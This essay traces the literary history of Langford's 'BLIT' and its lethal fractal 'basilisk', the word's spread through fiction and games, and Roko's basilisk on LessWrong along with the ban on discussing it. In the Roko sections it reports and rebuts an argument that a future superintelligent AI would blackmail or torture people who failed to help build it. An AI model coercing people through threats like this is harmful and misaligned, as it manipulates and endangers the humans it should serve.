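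Besides referring to Gödel, both authors use official documents, trace the danger to research on artificial intelligence, and describe evidence that kills anyone who examines it properly. Dizzard at his terminal also closely resembles Berryman, dead in his chair at Cambridge IV.

Langford may still have reached the idea on his own. He has consistently credited *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he doesn't mention Cherniak in his magazine piece or the Liptak interview. He might well have gone on from Hofstadter's book to *The Mind's I*, but that is only a guess. Two people who thought of the mind as a formal system could easily have wondered, independently, what its unprovable statement would be. The FAQ's compilers leave Cherniak out when they declare that "no one got it quite right". In the Encyclopedia entry, Langford puts Cherniak first and calls the explanation in "BLIT" similar.

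The main difference is that Cherniak's victims have to recognise the Riddle. This suits the Gödel explanation better than a picture does, because Dizzard and his student are already reading and reasoning when the Riddle affects them. Langford's version is far more frightening, though. The Riddle would make a poor weapon, because nobody can identify it and survive, and a passer-by would have to work through a lot of technical material to be in any danger.

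### What was new in 1988

Most parts of "BLIT" therefore have an earlier source. Fearn had a pattern that could harm viewers without an implant or any understanding on their part, van Vogt had something similar before him, and Cherniak had the mathematics. Even the cheap materials have a partial precedent. Philip E. High's *Speaking of Dinosaurs* (1974) has chalk marks that cause convulsions, rather like the Trembler. Flann O'Brien's *The Third Policeman*, written around 1940 and published in 1967, includes a paint whose colour leaves people temporarily blind and deranged.

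Langford seems to have introduced the stencil himself. Neither the FAQ nor the Encyclopedia entry includes an earlier story in which someone copies a lethal image onto walls, or in which street terrorists use one. The older weapons belong to aliens, armies and companies, while Robbo is a local thug with a can of paint who has no idea how the image works.

The fractals also seem to be Langford's addition. Detailed computer pictures of the Mandelbrot set became widely known only in the 1980s, so Hoyle and Anthony could hardly have used them. Fractals gave Langford a reason why an ordinary hobbyist might come across a lethal image by accident at home.

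Langford's combination matters more than any single part because each part removes a way of escaping. In A. M. Low's *Adrift in the Stratosphere* (1937), a Martian broadcast slowly drives the heroes mad until they think of switching off the radio. Hoyle's scientists could decline the cloud's offer, and Gibson's hackers could stay off the network. Someone walking past Langford's image on a wall has no such choice, because they see it before they know what it is. They are at risk whatever their intelligence and without using any equipment.

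The idea of information that kills, and even the Gödel explanation for it, predate "BLIT". Langford added a form of it that a person with no special knowledge could use against strangers in the street. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better than the claim that he invented the basilisk, though a forgotten magazine story could still disprove it.

### Who called it a basilisk

In "BLIT" (1988), "basilisk" is only a codeword on a secret file, and the characters call the images BLITs. A character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) mentions the "Langford Mind-Erasing Fractal Basilisk", a phrase that Langford's website, Ansible, traces to "BLIT". Egan seems to have taken the name from the codeword, and he used it for the image itself five years before Langford's FAQ did.

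Other names were still in use. Ken MacLeod wrote of the "Langford visual hack" in 1998, and Langford's own magazine piece refers to "deadly fractal cockatrices", after another mythical creature with a fatal glance. The FAQ did the most to establish "basilisk" as the name within the series. Its invented newsgroup has the word in its title, and one of its ten questions is about the word's origin. The compilers answer that the mythical reptile turned people to stone and was safe to view in a mirror, a description closer to Medusa.

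An online article had called the same theme the "motif of harmful sensation", which is accurate but clumsy. Langford titled his Encyclopedia entry "Basilisks" and applied the word to earlier works whose authors had never used it in that sense, so Bierce's 1889 story became "an early text basilisk". This may be partly why readers think he invented the device, since anyone who looks up the older examples now finds them under a name from his story.

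## Reviews, borrowings and the spread of the word "basilisk"

Most published comment on "BLIT" is favourable and very short. John Clute wrote that it "gives off a steely medusoid glare" and that "one is very glad the tale is so short". He also compared the lethal image to a caltrop, a spiked piece of metal that soldiers scatter on the ground to injure horses and people. The comparison suits a weapon that Robbo leaves in the street for any passer-by. Clute co-edited *Interzone: The 4th Anthology* (1989), which reprinted the story, so he was not a neutral judge. But he was right about the length, because Langford's explanation of the images gets less convincing as he adds to it, and the story's seven pages keep it brief.

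Mike Ashley noted in *Science Fiction Rebels* (2016), a history of the genre's magazines in the 1980s, that the story departs from Langford's usual humour. That is true of "BLIT", but the first sequel is partly an office comedy and the FAQ is a spoof. Susie Vrobel wrote in *Fractal Time* (2011) that the story had become well known for its fractal patterns. Gary Westfahl's encyclopedia *Science Fiction Literature through History* (2021) mentions it under "Dimensions", but describes the images as driving people insane instead of killing them.

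These remarks are weak evidence of the story's reputation. Few people bother to attack a short magazine story in print, so the scarcity of hostile reviews doesn't show that everyone liked it.

The clearest sign of approval is the 2001 Hugo Award for Best Short Story, which went to "Different Kinds of Darkness". Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for the Hugos, and they had chosen Langford as best fan writer every year since 1989. They were therefore unusually well disposed towards him, but this was his first Hugo for fiction. The winning story is also the gentlest in the series, since the picture fails to kill the hero, and readers can follow it without having read the others.

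After the 1989 anthology, "BLIT" appeared as a free copy on the website infinity plus, and then in the 2004 collection. The free copy probably did the most for the story's later reputation. Langford gave readers its address in *What if ... the human brain could be hacked into?*, and Singler cites it in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*. *comp.basilisk FAQ* appeared in *The Big Book of Cyberpunk* (2023), an anthology of more than 1,100 pages. Cyberpunk is the branch of science fiction about hackers, networks and street crime. The FAQ is an unusual example because the governments in it have banned nearly everything that makes the genre's networks exciting.

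### Three novelists

Some science fiction writers took to the idea quickly. Bruce Sterling, one of the original cyberpunks, sent Langford a fan letter, and others put Langford's name in their novels.

In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a character thinks spies may be monitoring her computer terminal, so she types a warning that she is about to display the Langford basilisk. She doesn't need to have the image for this to work, because looking away is easy and a spy who wrongly assumes she is bluffing will die.

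The narrator of Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) belongs to a force that guards humanity against hostile post-human minds on Jupiter. She regards the "Langford visual hack" as only a meme, an idea that spreads as people copy it from one another, and wonders what kind of twisted mind starts these things. The meme has come down the centuries "like an old joke", and it wastes resources because people keep acting on the tiny chance that someone could really make such a hack.

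This is the sharpest criticism of the story in print, though MacLeod meant it as a joke. Each precaution seems sensible because it takes little effort and a working image would be a disaster. But nobody can prove that no such image exists, so nobody can ever decide to stop, and the effort keeps adding up. If the narrator is right, Langford did release harmful information, but it takes up people's time instead of killing them. In his magazine piece, Langford replied that he hoped she was right to believe the images are impossible, adding, "I really do."

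Langford also keeps a list of Charles Stross's borrowings on his website. "Router", a story that became part of the novel *Accelerando* (2005), mentions "neural wetware-crashing Langford fractals", where "wetware" means the brain. In *The Fuller Memorandum* (2010), the "Langford Death Parrot" is a ward, or magical protection. That novel belongs to Stross's Laundry series, about a secret British agency in a world where the wrong computation can summon monsters. The series' bureaucratic comedy resembles that of "What Happened at Cambridge IV". Stross borrowed the Parrot openly, but the resemblance is no evidence that he borrowed the comedy too, because many other writers have made fun of the civil service.

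In his SF Encyclopedia entry, Langford writes that "BLIT" and the related stories "proved mildly influential in sf circles", and says that these three novelists have acknowledged them. He is not an impartial judge of his own influence, but the claim is modest and easy to check because his surname appears in the novels. The word "circles" fits, since Egan and Stross had both published early stories in *Interzone*. Each of these references is partly a friendly joke between colleagues, and none of the three novelists built a novel around the image.

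### From weapon to guard

The computer game *Frontier: First Encounters* (1995) also uses Langford's name. Its news journals describe the Langford Basilisk, a fractal that instantly kills anyone who sees it and that home computers are now powerful enough to draw. The game's designers therefore drew on the story's hobbyists and their Fractal Star, which most later writers have ignored in favour of the Parrot.

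Volunteers on the SCP Wiki write about a secret organisation that locks up dangerous anomalies. One of the wiki's most famous pages, SCP-001, has a "Berryman-Langford memetic kill agent", named after Langford and his invented scientist. This image kills anyone who opens the file without permission, but authorised staff have been inoculated against it, much as Jonathan's club has in Whitcutt's theory. "Memetic" is a strange word for the image because a meme spreads when people pass it on, and this image kills its viewers before they can do so.

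Egan, Stross and the SCP writers all use the image to keep intruders out. Langford joked in the FAQ about Microsoft protecting its software this way. An image that guards a file is closer to Gibson's black ice than to the Parrot, because it threatens only intruders. It is also much easier to fit into an adventure story, because a writer can put one lethal picture in front of a secret without working out how a society would live with thousands of them in its streets.

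In the role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* (2009), an alien virus uses "basilisk hacks" on the minds of those who perceive them. The term probably goes back to Langford, but by then the game's designers could have found the word "basilisk" in several places.

### Resemblances

Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) is the best-known novel with a similar idea. In the novel, a computer virus crashes the brain through the visual cortex, and Stephenson connects it to an ancient virus of language and the legend of Babel. Its visual pattern affects programmers because they have learned to read binary code, so most people could look at it safely. Langford discusses the novel in the Encyclopedia but doesn't suggest that Stephenson borrowed from him.

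Readers have long noticed the resemblance. In *Most 200{0,1} prescient SciFi author?*, Finch (2001) replied to someone who had said that Stephenson's deadly snow pattern made her cringe. He was sure that a short story from the 1980s had used the idea first, but he couldn't remember its title. Egan's joke about the Langford basilisk led him to Langford's bibliography, where he recognised "What Happened at Cambridge IV". That story dates from 1990, so he may have been thinking of "BLIT" instead.

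Eugene Leitl forwarded Finch's message to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. So at least a few people in those circles knew of Langford's stories by January 2001. The message is good evidence that Langford came before Stephenson, but Finch did not know what Stephenson had read.

The same caution applies to "I, Borg", a 1992 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. The crew consider showing a paradoxical geometric figure to the Borg, a race of cyborgs who share one mind, hoping the Borg will exhaust themselves trying to analyse it. This is close to the Gödel explanation in "BLIT", but *Gödel, Escher, Bach* was a bestseller, and the scriptwriters could have started from it too.

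The vampires in Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) are an extinct species of predator rather than supernatural beings. A fault in their nervous system, the "Crucifix Glitch", gives them seizures when they see lines crossing at right angles, and they died out once humans began to fill the landscape with buildings. In the sequel, *Echopraxia* (2014), revived vampires find sights and words that have a similar effect on people. Watts explains the glitch as a flaw in one species, without relying on a theorem, and it resembles real pattern-sensitive epilepsy at least as much as it resembles the Parrot.

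In "Plaything" (2025), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a man holds a drawing up to a police camera. The drawing takes over a government computer, which sends out a signal that affects human brains. A picture that attacks a computer is close to Langford's original idea, which started from the failings of pattern-recognition software. But by 2025 a writer interested in basilisks was at least as likely to have come across the word in an argument about artificial intelligence as in Langford's work.

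### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded. Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI whose goals matched what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Such an AI could save more lives the earlier it was built, so it might resolve to punish anyone who had known of the dangers facing humanity and not given everything they could to help. People who had never thought about the matter would have nothing to fear, so reading the argument could put the reader in danger.

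LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain how an AI could influence people who lived before it existed. In this game, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get only $1 each.

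But if a woman plays against an exact copy of herself, both will make the same choice, so she can only end up with $10 or $1, and she should cooperate. The two choices are connected even though neither player causes the other's. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless decision theory" that takes such connections into account, even between players who live at different times. Roko applied it to threats. If someone today could work out exactly how the AI would reason, they would know whether it would punish them, and its threat could affect them before anyone had built it.

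Most LessWrong users who replied rejected the argument. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't change their past behaviour, so it would waste resources. A theory that lets two players cooperate also doesn't require either of them to give in to blackmail, and threatening someone who is known to ignore threats achieves little. Yudkowsky later added that nobody, himself included, knew enough about such an AI to be open to its blackmail even if they tried.

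Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind, but many later accounts present his argument as an appeal for donations to AI research.

### How it became a basilisk

RationalWiki, a website that is very critical of LessWrong, gives the fullest history of the name in its article *Roko's basilisk*. The user jimrandomh reportedly commented on Roko's original post that the idea resembled the image in "BLIT". Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within hours, and for some months people called the post "the Forbidden Post". RationalWiki traces the phrase "Roko's basilisk" to another user, cousin_it, in February 2011.

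The discussion in which cousin_it used the phrase survives under the title *BOOK DRAFT* and is about a planned book on ethics and superintelligence. Nobody there explains the phrase, so the participants evidently knew what it referred to. One of them objects that Roko "did not originally propose a basilisk at all", only a new solution to an obscure problem in game theory. Roko's post did offer a way to escape the punishment, based on the theory that every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe. A person who bought a lottery ticket and firmly resolved to donate the winnings would win in one of those branches, and Roko thought the AI might accept that as payment.

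LessWrong's own account traces the name to the mythical reptile and doesn't mention Langford. The two explanations are compatible, since he took the word from the same reptile, but the link to "BLIT" depends on a second-hand report of one deleted comment. The link is still plausible, because transhumanists had mentioned Langford's stories nine years earlier and the two uses of the word are close. LessWrong defines a basilisk as any information that harms or endangers those who hear it, and Langford uses the word in nearly the same sense in the Encyclopedia.

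Roko's basilisk probably takes its name from Langford's work, but not its argument. The Parrot kills at a glance, whatever the viewer believes. Roko's argument could endanger only someone who follows it, accepts an unusual theory of decisions and expects the AI to carry out its threat. RationalWiki adds that they must also regard a computer simulation of themselves as themselves, because a simulation may be all the AI has left to torture. David Auerbach pointed out in *Slate* in 2014 that the argument is no threat to people who don't hold the theories behind it. Among the older stories, it is much closer to *Macroscope*, in which the signal destroys only minds clever enough to understand it.

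RationalWiki describes readers who were badly distressed by Roko's basilisk even though they were fairly sure it was silly. Roko mentioned someone who had terrible nightmares about it. Later in 2010 he wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. These are only anecdotes, and Gwern, another LessWrong user, thought that few members took the basilisk very seriously. But a person who lies awake over an idea they don't believe is a little like Robbo, who sits in his cell trying not to picture the Parrot.

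Singler treats the argument as implicit religion, meaning religious patterns in a setting that isn't officially religious. She told the science blog The Last Word on Nothing that it was interesting to see an "explicitly secular community" take up religious narratives. The title of her article refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God, because a mistaken believer loses little and a mistaken unbeliever may go to hell. Roko's argument has the same lopsided stakes. The idea that ignorance of the argument is safe also has a religious parallel. RationalWiki's editors point out that many theologians have taught that God will spare people who never heard of the true faith. "Pascal" therefore describes the reasoning better than "basilisk", which describes only the risk of hearing it.

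### The ban

Yudkowsky first responded by calling Roko an idiot in a comment written partly in capital letters. He then banned the subject from LessWrong for several years. He later said that he had never thought Roko was right, but had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had immediately posted it publicly.

The ban made the idea famous. Outsiders assumed LessWrong's members believed the argument, and the members could not explain on their own site that they didn't, so RationalWiki was the main source on it for years. The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned Roko's basilisk in 2014, and in 2015 the musician Grimes named a character in one of her videos Rococo Basilisk. Many people who now use "basilisk" for a dangerous idea probably learned the word this way and have never heard of Langford.

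Yudkowsky defended the ban as a general policy on information hazards. EA Forum's *Information hazard* defines these as risks from spreading true information, and credits the concept to a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Neither basilisk fits the definition well. The Parrot is a shape, so it can't be true or false, and Roko's argument is unsound if his critics are right. The best example in Langford's series is the location of the basilisks in the Mandelbrot set, which the FAQ's compilers refuse to reveal. It is accurate information that somebody could use to kill people.

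According to the EA Forum article, the case for hiding such information depends partly on whether hiding it will work. A pair of very long numbers might stay secret for years, because nobody could guess them and few people could remember them. But Roko's idea can be repeated in a few sentences, and the ban gave people a reason to do so.
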